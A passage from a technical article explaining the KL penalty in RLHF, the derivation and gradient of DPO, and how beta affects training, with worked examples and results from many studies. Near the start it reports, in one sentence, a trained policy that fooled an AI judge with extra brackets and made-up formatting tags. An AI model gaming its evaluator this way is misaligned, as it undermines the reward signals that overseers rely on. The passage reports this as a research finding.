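| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the runs used early stopping, so here the KL penalty added a benefit beyond early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. The comparison slightly favours the regularised runs, because the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and the unregularised run had no penalty to tune.

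The benefit of the KL penalty seems to depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging the answers. Without regularisation, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the KL penalty it rose to 55.5%, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8%. In a similar run, a policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the KL penalty didn't help, and it lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52% to 44%.

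This fits the practice Lambert describes. Several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Lambert's group found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and it set beta to zero. Checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so these recipes aren't good evidence for dropping the penalty in RLHF.

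### How reinforcement learning applies the penalty

Computing the KL divergence exactly is infeasible because, like the partition function, it requires a sum over every possible response, so training estimates it from samples. The current policy generates a response, and both models compute the probability of each token. Suppose the response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9 under the reference policy. The log-ratios are 0.22, 0.69 and 0, which add up to 0.92. Multiplying this by a beta of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.046.

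The average log-ratio over many responses estimates the KL divergence only if the responses are sampled from the current policy. The expected log-ratio on responses from the reference policy is zero or negative, however far the current policy has moved from it.

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted beta during training to reach a target KL divergence. According to Lambert, they computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied beta by 1 + 0.1 × error at each update. With a target of 6 and a measured value of 9, the error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2 and beta rises by 2%. Runs with different random seeds ended at similar KL divergences, which made them easier to compare. Developers who still use the penalty mostly prefer a small fixed beta.

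In RLHF with PPO, developers subtract the penalty from the reward. Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, add it to the training loss instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if developers put the plain log-ratio in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and raising some lowers others. The penalty then has no systematic effect, and in the paper's experiments training was unstable at several values of beta.

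GRPO estimates the KL divergence at each token with a different formula, ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference policy's probability divided by the trained policy's. Suppose the trained policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the reference policy gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The log-ratios, −ln ρ, are 0.223 and −0.182, while GRPO's estimates are 0.023 and 0.018. Both pairs average 0.020, the true KL divergence, but GRPO's estimates vary much less.

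An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give the wrong gradient. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, training with GRPO's estimate was stable when the estimate was placed in the loss but collapsed when it was subtracted from the reward. Of the four combinations of estimate and placement, only the plain log-ratio in the reward has the correct gradient on average, and it produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

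## How DPO's sigmoid loss is derived and what its gradient does

The formula for the best KL-penalised policy can be inverted to give, for any policy, a reward under which that policy is the best one. Rafailov and colleagues used the inverted formula to fit a policy directly to comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models.

### Solving for the reward

For a reward r, the best policy is

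π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln π_opt(y | x) = ln π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

Solving for the reward then gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The first term is beta times the log-ratio, and the second depends only on the prompt. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, a reference policy that produces each response half the time and a beta of 1, the best policy produces the two responses 73.1% and 26.9% of the time. The log-ratios are ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and ln(0.269/0.5) = −0.620. Adding ln Z, which is 0.620, to each log-ratio gives the original rewards of 1 and 0.

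The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For responses A and B to the same prompt, β ln Z(x) appears in both rewards, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β ln(π_opt(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)) − β ln(π_opt(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)))

The partition function was the only part of the formula that nobody could compute. What remains requires just four probabilities, two from each policy.

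The β ln Z(x) terms cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. If A answered prompt x₁ and B answered x₂, the reward difference would still contain β ln Z(x₁) − β ln Z(x₂). DPO in this form therefore can't use comparisons across prompts, which Sun and colleagues found helpful for training reward models.

So far the formula describes the best policy for people's actual rewards, which nobody knows. The last step is to put the trainable policy π in its place and choose π's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

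loss = −ln sigmoid(β × margin)

margin = ln(π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)) − ln(π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x))

This substitution is valid for any π. If the reward r is β ln(π/π_ref), then π_ref × exp(r/β) equals π, whose probabilities already add up to 1, so π is the best policy for that reward. Each training step changes the implicit reward and its best policy together, so no reinforcement-learning stage is needed.

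The sigmoid comes from the Bradley-Terry model and the log-ratios come from the KL penalty, so either can change without the other. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that the same shortcut works for other losses on reward differences. Minimising such a loss over policies gives the best KL-penalised policy for the reward that minimises the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues also use the Plackett-Luce model to derive a version of DPO for full rankings, where the partition function cancels in the same way. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, says that developers use this version far less than the pairwise one.

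### Theorem 1: one reward from each class

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds. They prove in Theorem 1 that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β ln(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided β is positive and the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

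The proof subtracts β ln Z(x) from any reward r. The new reward is in the same class as r because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. The new reward also equals β ln(π_opt/π_ref), by the formula for the reward.

Each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two members of a class have this form, with policies π and π′, and differ by f(x). Then π′ = π exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) must be 0 and the two rewards are the same.

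Rewards of 1 and 0 belong to the same class as rewards of 101 and 100. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5 and beta is 1, DPO represents both pairs by implicit rewards of 0.380 and −0.620. This is the pair in the class whose partition function is 1, since 0.5 × exp(0.380) + 0.5 × exp(−0.620) = 1.

An implicit reward of zero therefore has a definite meaning, unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score of zero. It means that the policy and the reference policy give the response the same probability. Implicit rewards can't all be positive, because a policy can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards on individual tokens, where the arbitrary constant can depend on the text so far as well as on the prompt.

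Rafailov and colleagues also use the theorem to suggest why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting β ln Z(x) from the reward wouldn't change the best policy, but leaving it in can make the gradient estimates vary widely between samples. PPO usually compensates with a second network that predicts the expected reward, but this network can be hard to train. Other developers subtract the reward of a human-written response, which estimates that term from one sample. DPO needs no such correction. This explanation of PPO's instability is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

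The theorem guarantees that DPO can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, if the policy can be any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent the right policy, and the theorem does not help when no reward fits people's choices. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses these problems separately, bounding DPO's excess loss by one term for the limits of the network and another for how far the log-odds are from summing to zero around sets of three responses. A larger network can shrink the first term but not the second, and training on a finite dataset adds a further error.

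### A worked pair

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18, so it favours the rejected response by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The policy being trained starts as a copy of the reference policy, and after some training its log-probabilities are −19 and −21. The log-ratios are then +1 and −3, and the margin between them is 4. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.3, the predicted preference is sigmoid(0.4) = 0.599, and the loss is −ln 0.599 = 0.513.

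The table compares this policy with three others that have the same reference policy and beta.

| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Log-ratios | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20, −18 (start of training) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −19.5, −18.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.644 |
| −19, −21 | +1, −3 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.513 |
| −22, −24 | −2, −6 | 4 | 0.599 | 0.513 |

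At the start of training, every pair has a predicted preference of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, whichever response the reference policy favours. In the second row, the policy still produces the rejected response more often than the chosen one, yet its implicit rewards rank the two correctly. Wills and colleagues stress that the loss concerns whether the policy has moved towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and that such a move doesn't mean the chosen response is now more likely.

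In the last row, both responses have become less likely, but the loss is the same as in the row above because the margin is the same. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) links such drops in probability to the cancelled partition function, since nothing in the loss keeps the total probability of the two responses steady.

The margin of 4 means training has multiplied the odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by e⁴, or about 55. The predicted odds that a person prefers the chosen response are only 55 to the power of 0.1, or about 1.49 to 1.

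In the programming library PyTorch, the loss takes four lines:

```
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = ref_chosen - ref_rejected
margin = policy_gap - reference_gap
loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * margin).mean()
```

Each input is the log-probability of a whole response, summed over its tokens. The code groups the terms by policy instead of by response, which gives the same margin. In the worked pair, the policy gap is −19 − (−21) = 2, the reference gap is −20 − (−18) = −2, and the margin is 2 − (−2) = 4. Because the reference policy is frozen, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training. Lambert says this halves peak memory use.

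### The gradient

The loss is −ln sigmoid(u), where u is beta times the margin. As with a reward model, its slope with respect to u is −(1 − sigmoid(u)). The reference log-probabilities are constants, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of u:

gradient of u = β × (gradient of ln π(chosen) − gradient of ln π(rejected))

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

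−β × (1 − sigmoid(β × margin)) × (gradient of ln π(chosen) − gradient of ln π(rejected))

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. Its three factors are:

- **Beta**, which scales the whole gradient.
- **The weight**, 1 − sigmoid(β × margin), which is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.401 for the worked pair. If the margin were −4 instead of 4, it would be 0.599.
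- **The direction**, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

Each pair contributes a gradient term that pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. The two responses share the network's parameters, so the chosen response's log-probability doesn't always rise after an update.

Without the weight, the gradient would be the same as for a simpler method that maximises the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues call this method unlikelihood and tried it with an optional coefficient to weaken the rejected response's term. The trained model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. The researchers left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

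The likely reason is that a log-probability can't rise above 0 but can fall without limit. Once the chosen response is fairly likely, the simpler method can keep improving its objective only by making the rejected response less and less likely, and nothing weakens that push. In DPO, the push weakens because the weight falls towards zero as the margin grows. The reference policy affects DPO's gradient only through this weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference policy from training. The published evidence for the collapse is a description and two sample outputs, which don't show whether losing the per-pair weighting or losing the reference policy mattered more.

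The shape of the weight seems to matter less than having one, but it can still affect results. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of losses that includes DPO's. In theory, all of them have the same optimal policy, and their gradients for a single pair differ only in weight. In dialogue tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some of the alternatives produced a higher win rate and more varied responses than DPO. This can happen because real training stops short of the theoretical optimum, and the weights affect which pairs it fits first.

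### DPO as classification

Like reward-model training, DPO is a form of logistic classification. Wills and colleagues analyse it this way, treating beta times the margin as the predicted log-odds. If a classifier could output any number for any pair, it would minimise its average loss by outputting the true log-odds of each preference, which would also maximise its accuracy.

They also bound how far accuracy can fall for classifiers that don't reach this optimum. If the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by e, accuracy is at most √(2e) below its highest possible value. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees only that accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best, so a small excess loss can still allow a substantial shortfall. "Accuracy" here means how often the margin has the right sign, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the policy generates good responses.

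Other classification losses produce other training methods. Tang, Guo and colleagues match the logistic loss to DPO, the hinge loss used in support vector machines to a method called SLiC, and a squared loss to IPO. The table gives each loss for several values of u, which is still beta times the margin.

| u | DPO: ln(1 + exp(−u)) | SLiC: max(0, 1 − u) | IPO: (u − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2 | 4 |
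| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0 | 4 |

The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin u exceeds 1, and minimizing the squared loss lowers u when it is above 1. DPO's loss keeps decreasing as u grows, so the margin can grow without limit.

The original version of SLiC for human feedback came out before DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes it as comparing the policy's raw log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and adding a supervised term to keep good responses likely. RRHF, from the same period, divided each log-probability by the response's length. Neither loss was derived by rearranging the KL-penalised objective, so DPO's main novelty was its link to that objective rather than the idea of training a policy directly on comparisons.

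### DPO as density estimation

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) starts from the strength form of the Bradley-Terry model. Rescaling the strengths of all possible responses to add up to 1 gives a probability distribution, which the paper calls the annotator's implicit preference distribution, p*. On this reading, a reward model trained on the annotator's choices estimates p*, because exp(reward) is proportional to p*.

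A policy is also a distribution over responses, so developers could use its log-probability as the score. With enough data, the best-fitting policy would be p* itself. DPO uses beta times the log-ratio instead, and its best policy is proportional to

π_ref × p*^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while p* gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With a beta of 1, multiplying the two probabilities for each response gives 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10, which normalize to 0.345, 0.310 and 0.345 under DPO's best policy. With a beta of 0.5, the best policy's probabilities are 0.206, 0.278 and 0.515. Dumoulin and colleagues confirmed the formula in a one-dimensional simulation with betas of 1, 4 and 16.

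DPO could recover p* exactly if annotators instead discounted how fluent a response was to begin with and chose according to how much p* raises its probability above the reference policy's. The formula for their choices would then match DPO's, and the best policy would be p*. Comparisons alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because both fit the same preference rates, with a different p* in each.

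Preferences over text probably don't follow raw probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator using a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The model would hardly ever generate a short sentence, but when the simulated annotator chose between sentences according to their probabilities, it preferred those of up to 20 tokens to those of 30 or more 97% of the time. Length lowers a sentence's probability, and adjusting for this reduced the rate to 5%. DPO should have less of this problem, since subtracting the reference log-probability removes much of the effect of length.

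Interpreting DPO as fitting a distribution also depends on how well the comparisons cover the possible responses. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) states that fitting preferences is equivalent to fitting a distribution when the dataset is large and its responses cover the whole response space. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so the policy's probabilities for all other responses depend on how the network generalises.

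### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and an existing sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs. They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying settings such as DPO's beta (from 0.05 to 5) and PPO's target KL divergence (from 3 to 12). Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

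DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It even beat PPO runs that used the classifier's scores as the reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't fully explain PPO's lower results. In theory, no policy can earn more reward at a given KL divergence than the best KL-penalised policy, so PPO must have failed to reach the optimum of its own objective, at least with these settings.

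The second task was summarising Reddit posts. The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO's results fell much more than DPO's, and in some cases dropped to the level of the original GPT-J. Further supervised training on only the chosen summaries barely improved on the SFT model. The researchers hardly tuned beta for this task, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

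Volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, also compared the two methods' summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. That would be about 2.6 standard errors above an even split if the judgments were independent, but the researchers assigned two people to each comparison, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

GPT-4's verdict on the same match-up depended on the prompt. DPO won 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when it also asked for concision. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's overall preferences better. With the first prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments slightly more often in this match-up (70% against 67%), although it favoured PPO overall.

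For dialogue, the DPO researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They had no suitable SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In GPT-4's evaluations, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen responses in the test set, and it performed about as well as or better than best-of-128 sampling with a reward model. The researchers also tried a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, so the dialogue results don't directly compare DPO with a working PPO model.

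GPT-4, the judge, made a clear mistake in one of the dialogue samples. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen response, "11", as the accurate answer.

The last experiment tested whether the summarisation models worked on news articles, a different kind of text. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's own 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, but both methods lost most of their comparisons.

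These results showed that DPO could work on real preference data with little tuning. They are weaker evidence that it beats PPO, because the largest model had 6 billion parameters, most of the win rates came from GPT-4, and the summarisation experiment compared DPO with only one PPO-trained model. Later studies have compared DPO with more carefully tuned PPO. Developers have since used DPO on much larger models, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B as examples. He adds that DPO needed surprisingly low learning rates.

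## What beta controls in DPO

Beta appears only once in the DPO loss, where it multiplies the margin inside the sigmoid. It affects both how large a margin fits the labels best and how strongly each pair affects the parameters during training. A smaller beta makes the best-fitting margin larger but the training steps towards it smaller.

### The KL coefficient divided by the noise

The derivation of DPO took the noise in people's judgments to have a scale of 1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, drops this assumption. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is D, the noise has a scale of s and the KL penalty has a coefficient of λ. People prefer the better response with probability sigmoid(D/s). The best KL-penalised policy has a margin of D/λ, so D equals λ times the margin, and the probability becomes

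sigmoid((λ/s) × margin)

DPO's beta is therefore λ/s, where s is the labellers' noise scale. If one response is worth 2 points more than another and λ is 0.1, the ideal margin is 20. Careful labellers with a noise scale of 1 choose the better response 88.1% of the time, and a beta of 0.1 recovers the margin of 20. Careless labellers with a noise scale of 2 choose it only 73.1% of the time, so beta should be 0.05 to recover the same margin. Keeping beta at 0.1 would give a margin of 10.

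The comparisons can't reveal this mistake, because they determine rewards only relative to the noise. Under the usual convention of setting s to 1, beta is the KL coefficient, and the ideal margin is the reward difference divided by beta. If 80% of people prefer A, the reward difference is 1.39, and the ideal margin is 13.9 with a beta of 0.1 or 139 with a beta of 0.01.

### A target without a limit

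In two-stage RLHF, training computes the KL penalty on responses newly sampled from the policy, so the penalty grows if the policy drifts from the reference model. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so the policy's probabilities for other responses could change a great deal without affecting the loss.

Beta therefore sets the margin at which training would ideally settle, unless all the labels for a pair favour the same response, in which case there is no finite margin. Beta doesn't cap the KL divergence, so to find out how far a DPO policy has moved from the reference model, developers have to sample from the policy and measure the divergence.

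### Smaller beta, smaller steps

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

−β × sigmoid(−β × margin)

At the start of training the margin is 0, so the size of the slope is beta/2, which is 0.05 for a beta of 0.1 and 0.005 for a beta of 0.01. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so cutting beta by a factor of ten shrinks the first step exactly as much as cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten. Cutting beta also makes the ideal margin ten times larger, so reaching it takes roughly a hundred times as many steps.

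Kruzhilov shows that beta multiplies the gradient for any reasonable noise distribution, not only the one that gives the sigmoid. With Thurstone's Gaussian noise, the slope starts at about 0.80 times beta, compared with 0.5 times beta for the sigmoid.

### The HelpSteer3 sweep

Kruzhilov tested the effect of beta by training a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons. All runs used SGD with the same learning rate and trained only small matrices added to the frozen network. With five random seeds for each beta, the final KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.04 per token at a beta of 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. If beta acted only as a KL coefficient, the divergence should have fallen steadily as beta rose. The gradients at the first logged step were proportional to beta to within about 2%.

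A denser sweep put the peak slightly higher, at 0.0025. The table gives some of its results. The last column, beta times the mean margin, is roughly the log-odds that the trained policy assigns to a typical label.

| Beta | KL per token | Mean margin | Beta × mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
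| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.69 |

These are large movements. A divergence of 1.00 per token adds up to about 200 over a 200-token response, while Rafailov and colleagues set PPO targets of 3 to 12 for whole responses in their film-review experiment. But at the smallest beta, log-odds of 0.01 mean a predicted preference of only 50.2%, so the policy had hardly started to fit the labels.

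Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model of when training stops. Progress on a pair becomes negligible once the slope falls below some threshold τ, which stands for the combined effect of random noise in the gradients, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β × sigmoid(−β × margin) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

final margin = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

The formula applies only when beta is above 2τ. Below that, the starting slope of beta/2 is less than the threshold τ, so training barely changes the model. As beta rises above 2τ, the final margin grows until beta is about 4.6τ, then shrinks.

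The location of the peak implies a τ of about 0.0006, so the region where training barely moves lies below a beta of about 0.0012. Fitting the formula to the mean margins instead gives a τ of 0.00064. Both estimates come from the same sweep, so their agreement is a fairly weak test of the model. The formula describes a single pair, and the best fit multiplies its predictions by about 0.35 to match the averages. With that adjustment, it gets the general shape right but only approximates the measured margins. It gives 150 at a beta of 0.0025 (measured 152), 94 at 0.01 (measured 75), and 7 at 0.3 (measured 12).

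In this model, a higher learning rate lowers τ, which moves the peak to a smaller beta. The value of 0.0025 is therefore specific to this training run and isn't a recommendation.

### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends on beta and the margin only through their product. A margin of 100 with a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 with a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313.

Kruzhilov produced this situation with two sets of runs on UltraFeedback. One used a beta of 0.01, and the other used a beta of 0.02 with half the learning rate. From the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data), their average losses on held-out pairs never differed by more than about 0.005. After six epochs, the losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the KL divergence was 0.81 per token with the smaller beta and 0.28 with the larger.

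The policies also performed very differently on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses to about 800 prompts with those from a GPT-4 model. The average win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, was 48.6% for runs with a beta of 0.01 and 62.4% for runs with a beta of 0.02. Their held-out losses were practically the same, so the loss would not have helped anyone choose between them.

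Runs with the same product of beta and learning rate don't always have the same loss. On Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, the held-out losses of two such runs differed by up to 0.03. Whether or not the losses match, they are useful for following one run or comparing runs that share a beta, but not for choosing beta.

### A rescaled loss

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting the starting loss, ln 2, and dividing by beta:

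loss = (ln(1 + exp(−β × margin)) − ln 2) / β

Neither change affects which policy is best. The slope is now −sigmoid(−β × margin), which starts at −0.5 for any beta. The margins of 100 and 50, which previously had the same loss, now have losses of −38 and −19.

Under SGD, the rescaled loss produces the same updates as ordinary DPO if its learning rate is beta times DPO's, so retuning DPO's learning rate can achieve the same results. In eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the average length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for ordinary DPO and 55.5% for the rescaled loss, a difference well within the noise (p = 0.63). The rescaled loss is only more convenient, because developers can change beta without also changing the step size.

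As beta approaches 0, the rescaled loss approaches −margin/2, which has the same slope however large the margin gets. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with this "unlikelihood" objective, and it produced summaries full of the word "when". Kruzhilov's models did learn with a beta of 0, but their training was less stable than with any positive beta.

In IPO, beta's effect on the gradient depends on how the loss is scaled. Kruzhilov writes the loss as (margin − 1/(2β))², whose slope starts at −1/β, so a smaller beta makes the first steps larger. Multiplying that loss by 4β² gives (2β × margin − 1)², which has the same minimum but a starting slope of −4β, so a smaller beta makes the first steps smaller.

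### How much AdamW hides

Most language-model training uses the AdamW optimiser instead of plain SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a factor that multiplies every gradient, as beta does, cancels out. It fails to cancel only when the gradients are so small that the constant added to the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, matters.

Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of training, this constant halves the step size when beta is about 10⁻⁵ for one model and about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for another. Both thresholds fall as the gradients grow. Consistent with these estimates, a Qwen3 model trained with AdamW on UltraFeedback stayed close to the reference policy at a beta of 10⁻⁶ or less and clearly learned at 0.001.

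Developers normally use a beta of at least 0.01, which is far above these thresholds. Betas so small that training barely moves the policy are therefore mainly a concern with SGD. With AdamW and ordinary values of beta, reducing beta should usually let the policy move further, as the KL interpretation suggests. However, AdamW does not make losses comparable across betas.

### Which beta gives the best responses?

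A policy that moves further from the reference model isn't necessarily better, so choosing beta requires measuring response quality. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) did this for the 7-billion-parameter SFT models behind Zephyr and Tülu 2, training both on UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

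| Beta | Mistral 7B (Zephyr's SFT model) | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | degenerate text |

The best beta values were 0.01 and 0.02, and both models got much worse at values slightly below these. With about 800 prompts, a win rate of 16% has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, so the exact optimum is uncertain, though the Tülu model's collapse is clear.

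Liu and colleagues measured how often the trained Mistral policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This ranking accuracy did not reveal the drop in win rate. It rose from 49.5% at a beta of 0.1 to 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005, even though the win rate had already fallen at 0.005.

Tuning beta also changed which method looked best. ORPO, a training method with no reference policy, had scored above Zephyr, a model trained using DPO with a beta of 0.1. With a beta of 0.01, DPO beat ORPO's score of 14.7% in a comparable setting.

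In another sweep, Raychev and colleagues used online DPO for creative writing. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, an AI judge picked one, and DPO trained on the result. A separate "gold" judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories, rated the policies. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold Elo rating from 357 to 1122, which means the gold judge would pick the lower-beta policy's story about 99% of the time. The smoothed KL divergence rose from about 0.06 to 0.89. Lowering beta didn't always help, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Because 0.002 was the smallest value tested, the best beta may be lower still.

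In contrast, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that beta had little effect on the final win rate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, collecting new comparisons in each. The final win rates were 92.3%, 92.8% and 92.1% for betas of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01.

Several differences between these experiments could explain the results:

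- **Fresh or fixed data.** Liu and colleagues' dataset stayed the same however strange the policy's own text became. In online DPO the judge sees what the policy currently writes, so it can mark down bad habits as they appear. This probably makes a very small beta safer.
- **Other settings.** Raychev and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so a run with a large beta may simply have moved too little in the time available. Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses and adjusted its strength whenever they changed beta, which may have evened out the results.
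- **Room to improve.** A win rate above 90% leaves little space for differences, whereas Elo ratings have no ceiling.
- **The judge.** The gold judge shared a model family with the AI judge that provided the training labels, and nobody checked the beta sweep with human readers.

The best beta also depends on the reference policy. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a stronger model that was compatible with the one being trained, the best beta was 1.0 for both models.

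For a fixed dataset with the SFT model as reference, it seems sensible to try beta values from 0.1 down to about 0.01 while watching for degenerate text. The online results favour lower values, but they come from one creative-writing experiment, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Published values

A large beta doesn't mean the same thing in every paper, because the coefficient in the KL-penalised objective can multiply the reward instead of the penalty. Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty by 0.1, so a paper that puts the coefficient on the reward would report 10 where others report 0.1. It's worth checking the formula before copying a number.

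Papers that use the same formula may describe beta's effect in opposite ways. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, say that a larger beta enforces stronger updates and a smaller one keeps the policy closer to the reference. Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, also says that a high beta causes excessive drift. In the KL interpretation, however, a high beta prevents drift. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a large beta makes early updates stronger but leaves a smaller final margin. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the policy moved further as beta rose to a peak value, then less far as beta rose beyond it.

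The values below all use the convention in which beta multiplies the margin. The first two come from Liu and colleagues.

| Recipe or experiment | Setting | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (2023) | fixed dataset | 0.1 |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | fixed dataset | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | fixed dataset, best of five values | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| He and colleagues (2026) | fixed dataset, one beta per model | best of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 |
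| He and colleagues (2026) | fixed dataset, one beta per pair | 0.03 to 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | three rounds of new comparisons | 0.03 |
| Raychev and colleagues (2026) | online DPO, default | 0.02 |

### Response length

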